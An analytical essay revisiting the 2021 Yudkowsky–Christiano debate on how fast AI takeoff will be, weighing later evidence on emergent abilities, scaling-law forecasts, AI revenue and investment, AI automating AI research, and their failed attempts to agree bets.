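One commenter under the first log predicted at least two examples in 2022, and at least 100 by 2030, of abilities improving out of proportion when a model became 100 times larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models, which was close to what Branwen had said.

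Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that scores jump when they count only exactly correct answers, while the probabilities a model gives to the individual pieces of a correct answer improve smoothly. The 30-step example works the same way. But a customer who needs a working program can't use one with only 29 of the 30 steps right, so for the customer the jump is real whichever metric researchers use. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows it improving gradually. That question matters less for the takeoff debate than whether anyone was tracking the finer metric beforehand.

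Some jumps may remain under any metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given level of difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This is a real threshold of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. But the task is artificial and researchers can study its threshold, so it is weak evidence about how often useful abilities depend on unknown thresholds.

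Falling perplexity doesn't guarantee that an ability will ever emerge, either. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on tasks requiring factual knowledge did not improve with scale the way procedural skills did, and suggests that some abilities may never emerge in a given type of model at any size. If so, a forecaster using the perplexity graph could also err by expecting progress that doesn't come.

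### Predicting particular abilities from scale

Researchers have since tried to predict task performance, which Branwen's imaginary forecaster couldn't do. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts task scores directly from training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) and the length of the prompt. Its formula held across a thousandfold range of training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists many such attempts but still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

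Scores are hardest to predict on tests where all the small models score close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues found a way around this by giving the models help. They put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, showed the whole solution with some words hidden, or had a stronger model influence each word the weaker model chose. With enough help, even small models got some problems right, and their scores rose smoothly as the help increased.

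More help had much the same effect as a bigger model, so the researchers could fit both with one formula:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) · σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)).

Here *C* is the logarithm of training compute or model size, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. *F* is a floor below which scores don't fall, and *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. The other constants come from fitting the formula to small models at every level of help. The researchers then set *H* to zero to predict how a large model would do on its own.

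They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, with a family of models called Delphi. Delphi models trained with fewer than about 10²² operations scored close to zero. The largest, trained with 10²³, scored 25.9%. A formula fitted with hints to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted that score to within 3 percentage points. The usual method, fitted to the same models without hints, gave a prediction 13 points too low. Its prediction was still 12 points too low when fitted to models trained with up to 10²² operations, a tenth of the largest model's compute. Across all the model families and tests in the study, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

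Both sides can use these results. The usual method failed where Branwen said it would, and someone following the Delphi scores would have seen almost no change until the last tenfold increase. But the ability was improving steadily all along, as Barnett's argument would suggest, and the small models contained enough information to predict it. Yudkowsky had complained that people can always find the right straight line afterwards. Hints partly answer this complaint, because researchers can choose them before anyone trains the large model, although in this study the large models already existed.

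The method also needs someone to write the test first. Two of the ways of giving hints require a worked solution to every problem, and the third requires a model that already does much better. Hints can therefore help predict when models will solve a known benchmark, which was Branwen's question, but not which unexpected ability will come next. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope the approach will help safety teams anticipate dangerous abilities and will extend to long tasks in which a model takes many actions. Yudkowsky worried mostly about tasks of that kind, but the study's own tests were questions with checkable answers.

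### Moving through the human range

On the first night, Christiano predicted that AI would "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". He thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would quickly go from much worse than humans to much better. Christiano expected AI's usefulness in each field to rise gradually until its output was comparable to people's, which he called a crossover point. From there, he estimated that AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. At that rate, AI would take six or seven years to go from a tenth of the human contribution to ten times the human contribution. If its impact doubled every two weeks, it would take about three months. For programming, he predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", with large gains in programmers' speed well before the end.

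A reader called RomanS thought Christiano might soon be proved wrong by early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 varied text tasks contributed by many researchers. As models grew from 10 million to 10 billion parameters, their overall score rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. Above 10 billion, the overall score rose much faster, and scores on some tasks went from near zero to almost human level.

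Another commenter suspected that the choice of tasks explained the acceleration. People contributing to a new benchmark would submit problems that small models couldn't solve, so many scores would start rising at about the same model size. The benchmarks OpenAI had used for GPT-3 showed no such acceleration, except in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues had similarly found fairly smooth improvement with size on most of their tasks. RomanS agreed that selection could produce the acceleration, and added that the early results covered only about 90 of the 206 tasks.

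These graphs also plot scores against model size, while Christiano's prediction was about time. A score that rises sharply between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters may take years to do so if laboratories increase the size of their models slowly, or a few months if they do it quickly. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and came out little more than a year later, so in that case a sharp rise with size was also a sharp rise over time.

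How quickly programs crossed the human range in the games from the earlier debate depends on how widely that range is defined. Chess programs took decades to go from beginner to world champion. Go programs took more than thirty years to reach a strong amateur level but only four more to beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo beat Lee five months after it beat Fan Hui.

Exams raise the same difficulty. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. By that measure, AI crossed most of the human range in one generation of models. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that OpenAI had used a weak comparison group and that GPT-4's true rank was considerably lower. Everyone who takes the exam has also studied law for years, so the gap between its bottom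 and top tenths is a small part of the gap between knowing no law and being a good lawyer.

Christiano's prediction holds up well when progress is measured from beginner to best expert, with credit for partial success. Programming has also gone broadly as he described, with weak assistants on sale for years before systems could do large jobs on their own. His prediction does worse over the narrower range from competent professional to best in the world, which AI has sometimes crossed in months. This range matters for his economic argument because many customers won't pay for work below a professional standard. If a system goes from just below that standard to far above it between two releases, there is little time to earn money from the versions in between.

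Those fast crossings give Yudkowsky's view of takeoff some support, but not much, since AlphaGo could play only Go. The slow crossings don't count heavily against it either, because he said on the first night that his more confident claims were about what happens after AI gets past a turbulent early stage, when minds could "get up to some weird stuff." When Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI were "a pretty big deal" in ten years without any sign of the core of general intelligence, he said he would be only mildly surprised. He could imagine developers building many useful systems for tasks with huge datasets, or for tasks like Go that a program can practice against itself.

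## Economic growth, investment and AI research done by AI

In the log of the first night, Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano makes several rough forecasts about the economy in the years before AI transforms the world:

- AI earns a few hundred billion dollars a year, which he thought technology companies could reach "pretty seamlessly" by redirecting research they already pay for. By the time companies are pouring money into automating AI research, revenue is probably in the trillions.
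- Spending on AI research, hardware research and new computing clusters also reaches trillions of dollars. For 2021 he guessed $10 billion a year for AI research and $100 billion for hardware research.
- Income from Codex starts below $10 million a year and then doubles every year.
- Nvidia's markup on its processors shrinks.
- World output grows by 10% in a single year. He thought this very likely, though it might come too late to be a helpful test.

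Yudkowsky said that trillions in revenue and investment sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effects from appearing in the growth figures until the end.

### Yudkowsky's argument from regulation

Yudkowsky thought developers would build impressive AI systems that most of the economy wouldn't use. In his view, airplanes and medical technology are expensive mainly because of regulation, and building houses is practically illegal. Perfect translation software wouldn't open any borders, because language isn't what keeps workers and goods out. He asked where there was room for a general AI revolution unless the AI was revolutionary enough to overthrow governments.

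A week later, in a discussion with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky argued that a driverless car able to handle 99% of road situations would work well in a new city with fenced roads and no other cars, but that nobody was building such cities. He found it very plausible that world output would double before AGI arrived if Earth had open borders and no limits on building or medicine.

Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes.

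Cotra pointed to work that customers never see and regulators mostly leave alone, such as designing chips, writing software and planning shipments. Google already used machine learning to divide work among its own chips. Yudkowsky considered Codex far more important than that, because a much better version could help in many parts of the economy. But he doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much.

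He allowed for exceptions such as Bitcoin and could imagine romantic chatbots becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years. If he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex or those chatbots. So he was ruling out trillions of dollars, but not tens or even hundreds of billions.

### Revenue and investment since 2021

*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) gives a September figure from unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives one for the end of July. The two figures add up to about $135 billion a year. Neither is audited, and both are yearly rates projected from recent sales, so they overstate what a fast-growing company has earned in the past twelve months. Even with a generous discount, the companies' combined revenue no longer looks far from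 Christiano's few hundred billion, and the world economy hasn't been transformed yet.

Investment has grown even more. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies spent $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend 77% more in 2026. If they keep to the plan, they will have spent over $1.1 trillion in two years. Not all of this is for AI (Amazon also builds warehouses), but Christiano's "trillions" included new computing clusters, so the comparison is fair. Investment is getting close to the level Yudkowsky called prohibited.

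Christiano had said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending rose about tenfold in one year. A 77% rise is very fast for companies this large, but it is far below a tenfold increase.

Yudkowsky thought that if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, an outside observer should weakly suspect that Christiano was right. He thought that spending of $10 trillion, Christiano's rough guess for the whole effort, might favor Christiano by a factor of about 20. Whether anyone has passed $50 billion depends on what counts as a project. Alphabet, Google's parent company, alone planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, but no company has reported spending $50 billion on one model.

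The $725 billion is still only about 0.6% of world output, which was about $117 trillion in 2025. Christiano thought that by the time AI took over AI research, making and developing hardware and software would account for 10–20% of output, or $12–23 trillion at today's size.

Christiano predicted a speculative boom in AI companies. Yudkowsky asked whether they would be worth more than Tesla or Bitcoin, both of which had soared without much effect on housing or steel. Christiano agreed about steel, and thought production might even fall as manufacturers switched to making computers. Share prices have since risen as he expected. In October 2025 Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion, more than Tesla and all bitcoins combined.

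### Coding tools

Codex reached most programmers through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft put on sale in June 2022 for $10 a month. Microsoft announced 400,000 subscribers after the first month. Even if only a quarter of them paid, Copilot was already bringing in $12 million a year, more than Christiano's starting point of $10 million.

Growth since then has been much faster than Christiano expected. Anthropic began general sales of Claude Code, which carries out whole programming tasks, in May 2025. By February 2026, the company said, the product was earning money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, another unaudited figure. An income of $10 million in mid-2022 that doubled every year would have reached about $120 million by then, so this one product was earning about 20 times what his curve implied. Growing from $10 million to $2.5 billion in that time requires income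 to double every five and a half months.

Christiano's rule about value and research costs fits the case of Claude Code better than his curve does, because Anthropic had spent billions on research before Claude Code earned anything, and weaker assistants had been making money for years.

Yudkowsky picked the right industry for a jump, but he also said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. The outcome was too fast to fit Christiano's curve, but it is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he allowed for such different outcomes. Yudkowsky also warned that income is a poor measure of value, because competitors can push prices down while the product becomes more useful.

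### Nvidia's sales and margins

Christiano was right about Nvidia for roughly a year. The company's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, fell from about 65% in the fiscal year ending January 2022 to 57% the following year. Between September 2021 and September 2022, its shares also fell slightly more than those of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer he had compared it with.

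Then demand for AI chips rose sharply, and Nvidia's gross margin stayed above 70% in each of the next three fiscal years. At a 65% margin, prices are 2.9 times the cost of production, and at 75% they are four times. Christiano's tenfold markup would require a 90% margin, so it can only have described particular chips, but competition should still have pushed the company-wide margin down. Quarterly sales rose from $6.5 billion in mid-2021 to $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*). These quarterly figures are not fully audited, unlike Nvidia's annual accounts.

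Christiano also predicted an eventual move away from Nvidia's type of processor, which has partly begun. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, but Nvidia's sales have kept growing. Christiano's miss doesn't count in Yudkowsky's favor, because Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own, and Christiano had told him that he couldn't claim in retrospect to have been right without one.

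Nvidia's sales also shouldn't be added to AI companies' revenue. Most are for data centers, so they measure how much companies are investing and only indirectly reflect customer demand for AI.

### World growth

The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by a little over 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. Growth was over 6% in 2021, but that was a recovery from the pandemic, and Yudkowsky had said such a recovery shouldn't count. Growth did not approach 10% in any of these years.

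The planned increase in AI investment from $410 billion to $725 billion equals about 0.27% of world output, so it could add up to a quarter of a percentage point to world economic growth in 2026. This estimate covers the direct effect of building data centers, not productivity gains from using them.

Productivity has been slower to respond. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

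These findings support Yudkowsky's claim that adoption is slow. He blamed both governments and sluggish companies, and so far companies look like the better explanation, since releasing an app doesn't require a regulator's permission. Economic growth hasn't yet proved either man wrong, because Christiano expected a year of 10% growth only close to the end.

### The crossover argument

Christiano argued that if AI systems get faster at improving AI every year, they will overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast. This argument doesn't depend on customers or regulators. If human researchers take a year to double AI's ability, he asked, why would AI overtake them only once it could double its ability in 10 seconds? He compared that expectation to predicting that human culture would be infinitely fast by the time it overtook biological evolution.

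In September he wrote out a possible series of doubling times. AI's ability doubles once a year for several years under human researchers. Then AI takes over the research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. Counting from the start of the last ordinary doubling, the total time in months is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12/(1 − 1/2) = 24.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Ability compared with the start |
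|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 6 months | 18 | 4 times |
| 3rd | 3 months | 21 | 8 times |
| 4th | 6 to 7 weeks | 22.5 | 16 times |
| 5th | about 3 weeks | 23.25 | 32 times |
| 10th | about 17 hours | 23.98 | 1,024 times |

A real system would run into physical limits before the end of the series. But the table shows that even this smooth process gives little warning. The first 12 months look like any other year, and everything unusual happens in the next 12. Christiano called this scenario the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible to him, and he thought it rather unlikely. He expected humans and AI working together to be faster than AI alone, so progress would speed up earlier.

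The total also depends heavily on how much each doubling speeds up the next. If every doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, the series adds up to 120 months instead of 24. If new ideas become harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them, every doubling takes a year and there is no explosion.

Yudkowsky didn't accept that the speed of AI research could be measured. He asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph, and when exactly early humans' intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

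He also asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole field, including any delays people caused, so his forecast would be wrong if human gatekeepers always held that output back. He allowed for a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI in research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds.

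### The criticality model

Christiano's essay had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops can change very suddenly, and used the physics of a nuclear pile as his example. In a pile, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each generation has *k* times as many neutrons as the last, then after *n* generations

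*N* = *N*₀ × *k*ⁿ.

| Multiplication factor *k* | After 1,000 generations | After 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 37% of the start | 0.0045% of the start |
| 1.001 | 272% of the start | about 21,900 times the start |

Although the two factors differ by only 0.2%, the second pile has about seven times as many neutrons as the first after 1,000 generations, and about 485 million times as many after 10,000. Yudkowsky concluded that mediocre self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before great self-improvement.

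*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the real case. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi raised the pile's factor to 1.0006. Its radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold. If he had raised the factor by another 0.65%, the pile would have exploded. Fermi avoided this because he understood the physics and had predicted what the pile would do. According to the page, nobody understands AI anywhere near that well.

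A process with a factor above one can still grow slowly. At a factor of 1.0006, the number of neutrons took about 1,155 generations to double. That was only two minutes, because each generation lasted about a tenth of a second. If a generation of AI research took a month and the factor were 1.001, doubling would take about 58 years. For a sudden takeoff, the factor has to jump well above one, or the generations have to become very short.

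The model also allows for warning signs below the threshold. A pile whose factor *k* is below one still multiplies any neutrons that come from outside. Each outside neutron leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, which is 2 at a factor of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If human research corresponds to the outside neutrons, AI has already doubled research output at a factor of 0.5. As long as the factor rises gradually and the generations are short enough for the chains to finish, people should see a large speed-up before research can sustain itself. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires the factor to skip most of the range below one. He had reasons to expect this jump, such as a missing piece of general intelligence, but they don't come from the nuclear formula.

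A commenter under the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano objected to the analogy with a nuclear pile. A pile has two quantities, the amount of fuel and the number of neutrons. The fuel sets the multiplication factor, which determines whether the number of neutrons explodes or dies out. In the simplest models of self-improvement, intelligence is the only quantity, and it determines its own growth. The commenter thought fire was a better comparison, since a fire needs enough heat to sustain itself and then produces more. The objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's general point, because fire also has a threshold. But we can learn little about AI from the gap between 0.999 and 1.001 unless somebody can say what the factor is and what changes it.

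### From two hours to two years

In Christiano and colleagues, Cotra described this disagreement more clearly. She recalled Yudkowsky saying that AI might go from below human level to far above it in two hours during a foom, or in a couple of years if progress was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She asked both men how likely they thought different speeds within that range were.

Christiano said there was "no way" a foom would take two hours, because an AI that can foom in two years would come before one that can foom in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but they disagreed about whether the slower AI would come more than two years earlier and so have time to finish first.

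Christiano thought one could draw a smooth graph of how long each new AI would need to foom without human help. His natural guess was that this time halves every year as hardware and software improve. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate an AI that needs two years would arrive 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would finish 11 years before the faster one exists. For the faster AI to finish first, the time would have to halve at least every eight weeks or so.

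Yudkowsky didn't think the graph would be smooth. He said that GPT-3 wouldn't foom even if it had a billion times longer to think than the systems of 30 years later. Christiano agreed about GPT-3, which he thought would just keep producing web pages. But he believed that a large engineering project could already build a system that would foom extremely slowly, and that nobody had built one because it would be useless.

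Cotra then suggested that both men expected the time to foom to drop from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expected that first number to be small, while Christiano expected it to be large and then to fall over many years. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. The drop from infinity also fits the nuclear model, because a pile below the threshold would never explode.

The graph is hard to test because nobody can safely let an AI try to foom and time it. Christiano based his guess of one halving a year on ordinary progress, such as the fall in computing power needed to recognize images. This is reasonable evidence about how quickly the time falls once it is finite, but not about its starting value.

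### AI speeding up AI research since 2025

AI companies have begun publishing measurements of the feedback Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about, in which AI speeds up AI research. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers Anthropic's report on its own engineers. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, and code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

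That month, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But Help Net Security (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

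Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both also benefit when investors believe their systems are improving quickly.

Writing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes up a share *s* of researchers' time and becomes eight times faster, research becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/8) times faster. That is 1.4 times with a share of 30%, and 1.8 times with 50%. Coding would have to take up 57% of the work for research to become twice as fast, the point Christiano had described. This assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which the study of software releases gives some reason to doubt.

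Independent tests suggest that the other parts of research remain difficult for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results, though two cases are a very small sample. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

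Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark is more impressed by how quickly AI systems have learned to do longer tasks. In 2022, they could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, according to *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). That rose to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026, which is about a 1,440-fold increase, or one doubling every four to five months. Clark points out that much of AI researchers' work consists of tasks that take a few hours.

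Christiano described a series of doublings that take less and less time, and steady doubling, however fast, does not yet fit that pattern. In January 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures these task lengths, did find faster progress, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 compared with about seven months over 2019–2025. But companies also increased their spending enormously in those years, and more computing power would have sped up progress even if AI had done none of the research. Separating the two effects would require knowing how fast AI would have improved with the same money and people but no AI assistance.

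*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, works through simple models of how AI could speed up AI research. In an introduction published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways, which has caused a lot of confusion. A company can therefore report recursive self-improvement because AI writes its code, while a critic denies it because progress isn't accelerating, and both can be right.

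In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops. Better technology in one area helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

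In this result there is a threshold, as Yudkowsky insisted, but the full effect of crossing it takes years to appear, as Christiano expected. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it can't show whether AI will reach that point gradually.

The companies' measurements are better evidence on that question. In 2021 Christiano said AI would automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said it sounded like AI would do all the research only after the end of the world, though he didn't want to commit to that until he understood what Christiano meant. AI now does a substantial part of the work, as Christiano predicted. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is much steeper than his yearly doublings. If the ratio of work that Claude leads to work that it doesn't kept growing at the same rate, Claude would lead over 90% by February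 2027. Two data points can't support a forecast, but they show that gradual automation could be over within a year or so.

Christiano also named economic signs that would favor Yudkowsky. One was low growth in the AI industry, but the opposite has happened. Another was a giant project by Google to automate itself without much effect on the rest of the economy. He seemed to rule this out before a four-year doubling of world output. Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to automate their own research while the economy grows at about 3% a year. They already affect the rest of the economy, since customers pay them more than $100 billion a year. But if they automate their research before growth picks up, Yudkowsky will have been right about which comes first.

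## The search for bets and why it mostly failed

In 2021 neither man wanted to wait for the economy to settle the argument. Yudkowsky had written that people who accept essays like Christiano's get "caught flatfooted" by developments such as AlphaGo. Christiano thought this was nonsense, and in his first message that September night he offered to bet. He said any predictions he could derive from Yudkowsky's views for 2015–2020 had been more wrong than right, and he expected Yudkowsky's bets about 2025 to go the same way. Yudkowsky thought events in those years had gone even further in his direction than he had expected.

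In the comments that November, Christiano widened the offer to any topic in AI, science or technology and let Yudkowsky choose. He suggested benchmark scores, self-driving cars, investment, company valuations and solar power. He also relayed a scoring method from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, in which they could take ten quantities and count how many had a year with four times as much change as any earlier year.

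Christiano also listed subjects on which he expected Yudkowsky to forecast badly, and some of these can now be checked. He thought Yudkowsky was underconfident that AI spending would keep growing and overestimated DeepMind's lead over other laboratories. He looks right on both, since spending has grown enormously and OpenAI and Anthropic have built many of the leading language models since then. He also thought that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had recently earned almost as much. That prediction looks worse, because coding tools went from modest sales to billions of dollars within a few years. None of these counts as a bet, because Yudkowsky never gave figures of his own.

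### The candidates

Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its annual growth would be closer to twofold than tenfold. Doubling every year would take it to $3.2 billion by 2026. Yudkowsky thought the number of users could jump, but he doubted that any company could keep competitors out and charge much, so a jump might not show up in revenue. Christiano expected the number of users to rise gradually too, but found users harder to define than dollars. Their discussion of translation ended there. General chatbots now do translation along with many other tasks, and the companies that run them don't report what translation earns, so Christiano's forecast is very hard to score.

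They came closer to a bet on romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars had "freedom-of-the-road". But he worried that cars might earn $10 billion in some restricted setting with existing technology, and he wouldn't have been surprised if Chinese chatbots had already passed $1 billion. Christiano asked whether "freedom-of-the-road" meant something more ambitious than driverless taxis and trucks. Neither gave a probability for which would come first.

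By the end of 2025 both industries were probably well short of their targets. The analytics firm Appfigures expected companion apps to earn about $120 million that year. Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, gave about 15 million rides, which would bring in $300 million at $20 a ride. Companion apps were proportionally closer to their target, but these figures leave out some driverless car companies and everyone who treats a general chatbot as a partner, and a bet would have needed a rule for such cases.

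Yudkowsky looked for events that would make him feel he was living in Christiano's world. He suggested a four-year doubling of world output, ordinary good programmers earning $10 million or $20 million a year, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano rejected the last two. He never expected many programmers to earn over $10 million, and he expected people to have faced the danger from AI well before a $10 trillion training run. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024. A few AI researchers have received offers worth tens of millions of dollars, but Yudkowsky meant ordinary programmers.

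Christiano suggested a softer version, saying that events usually weaken a worldview modestly instead of falsifying it. He assumed that he gave $1 billion training runs a much higher probability than Yudkowsky did. In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models costing about $1 billion were already in training. Christiano would probably have won some credit if Yudkowsky had named a lower probability beforehand.

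The most direct test was economic growth. Early in 2022 Christiano gave a probability of more than 25% to four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. The growth would count only if both men agreed that it felt like automation. This growth threshold is weaker than his definition of slow takeoff, because four years of 10% growth raise output by only 46%. World growth is still about 3% a year, and the bet could stay open for almost two more decades.

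Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly found a bet in the Riemann hypothesis, a famous and still unsolved problem connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Christiano put the chance of an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year at one in three, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. Yudkowsky was confident that there would be no such growth before the world ended, but much less confident about the proof. He gave a proof before the end about 65% if the end was fairly far off, and 40% if it came within five years. The next day Christiano said he wouldn't find a proof very surprising either, and by then most of the apparent disagreement had disappeared.

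They made the most progress when Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky asked about transformers, and Christiano found in the original paper that they had matched earlier translation systems with roughly a tenth of the computing power for English to French and a hundredth for English to German. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view, but he expected such gains to shrink as fields grew. He said it would count significantly against him if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, by a factor of ten on translation in the next year.

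Yudkowsky was encouraged, since he expected more gains as big as the one from transformers. They imagined a translation program that DeepMind might release in 2023 and tried to agree in advance how to judge it. The clean test would be whether a new method could match the old record with a tenth of the computing power. But laboratories usually introduce a new method and a bigger model together, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish the data needed to separate their effects. OpenAI bore out his doubt in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 without disclosing how much computing power it had used.

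### Why the offers didn't become bets

Christiano and Yudkowsky both predicted the near future by extending existing trends. Yudkowsky didn't think his view obliged him to bet against a trend line that had been straight for years, and he expected researchers to keep improving their scores on any benchmark people watched. Cotra suggested choosing a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break, and that he and Christiano would both look at the same data before choosing their numbers.

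Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an imaginary conversation in which AI systems had been taking less and less time to go from human level to far above it. He would cite this as evidence for his view, and Christiano would call it a fine trend and predict that it would continue. Yudkowsky would object that this was his trend and that Christiano ought to predict a constant time, and they would fail to bet. He thought they might do better if each saw only the figures for two early years, such as 2010 and 2011, and had to guess the rest. But this would also require them to know little about the subject, and Christiano knew a great deal about AI.

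Cotra then proposed looking for places where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Shulman pointed to a tournament of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Christiano was willing to take a side on such questions, and Yudkowsky said he would give him credit for beating the superforecasters. But Yudkowsky wouldn't promise to bet on their side, because they had been wrong about AlphaGo and Christiano knew the field. Such bets could have tested Christiano's forecasting skill without showing which man was right about takeoff.

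The problem with the growth bet was instead that Yudkowsky, if he was right, could collect only when the world was about to end. Christiano tried to define an earlier point at which Yudkowsky would win, such as world output growing by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Even then, Christiano found it unsatisfying to settle the bet so close to the end and on rather arbitrary conditions.

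Paying in advance removes the financial part of the problem. Econlib (2017) published the terms of such a bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of 2017. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The world doesn't count as ended while biological humans still live on its surface.

The bet is effectively a loan that Yudkowsky need not repay if the world ends. Suppose he could otherwise borrow at an interest rate *r* above inflation. He breaks even if his probability of the end is

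*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

This is 50% with no interest and about 35% at 2%. Christiano could have paid in advance for the growth bet in the same way. But he and Yudkowsky wanted to learn whose reasoning to trust, and nobody could learn that from a payment made in 2022. When they discussed this on the first night, Yudkowsky saw a tiny benefit in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but thought everything would probably be clear by then without a bet.

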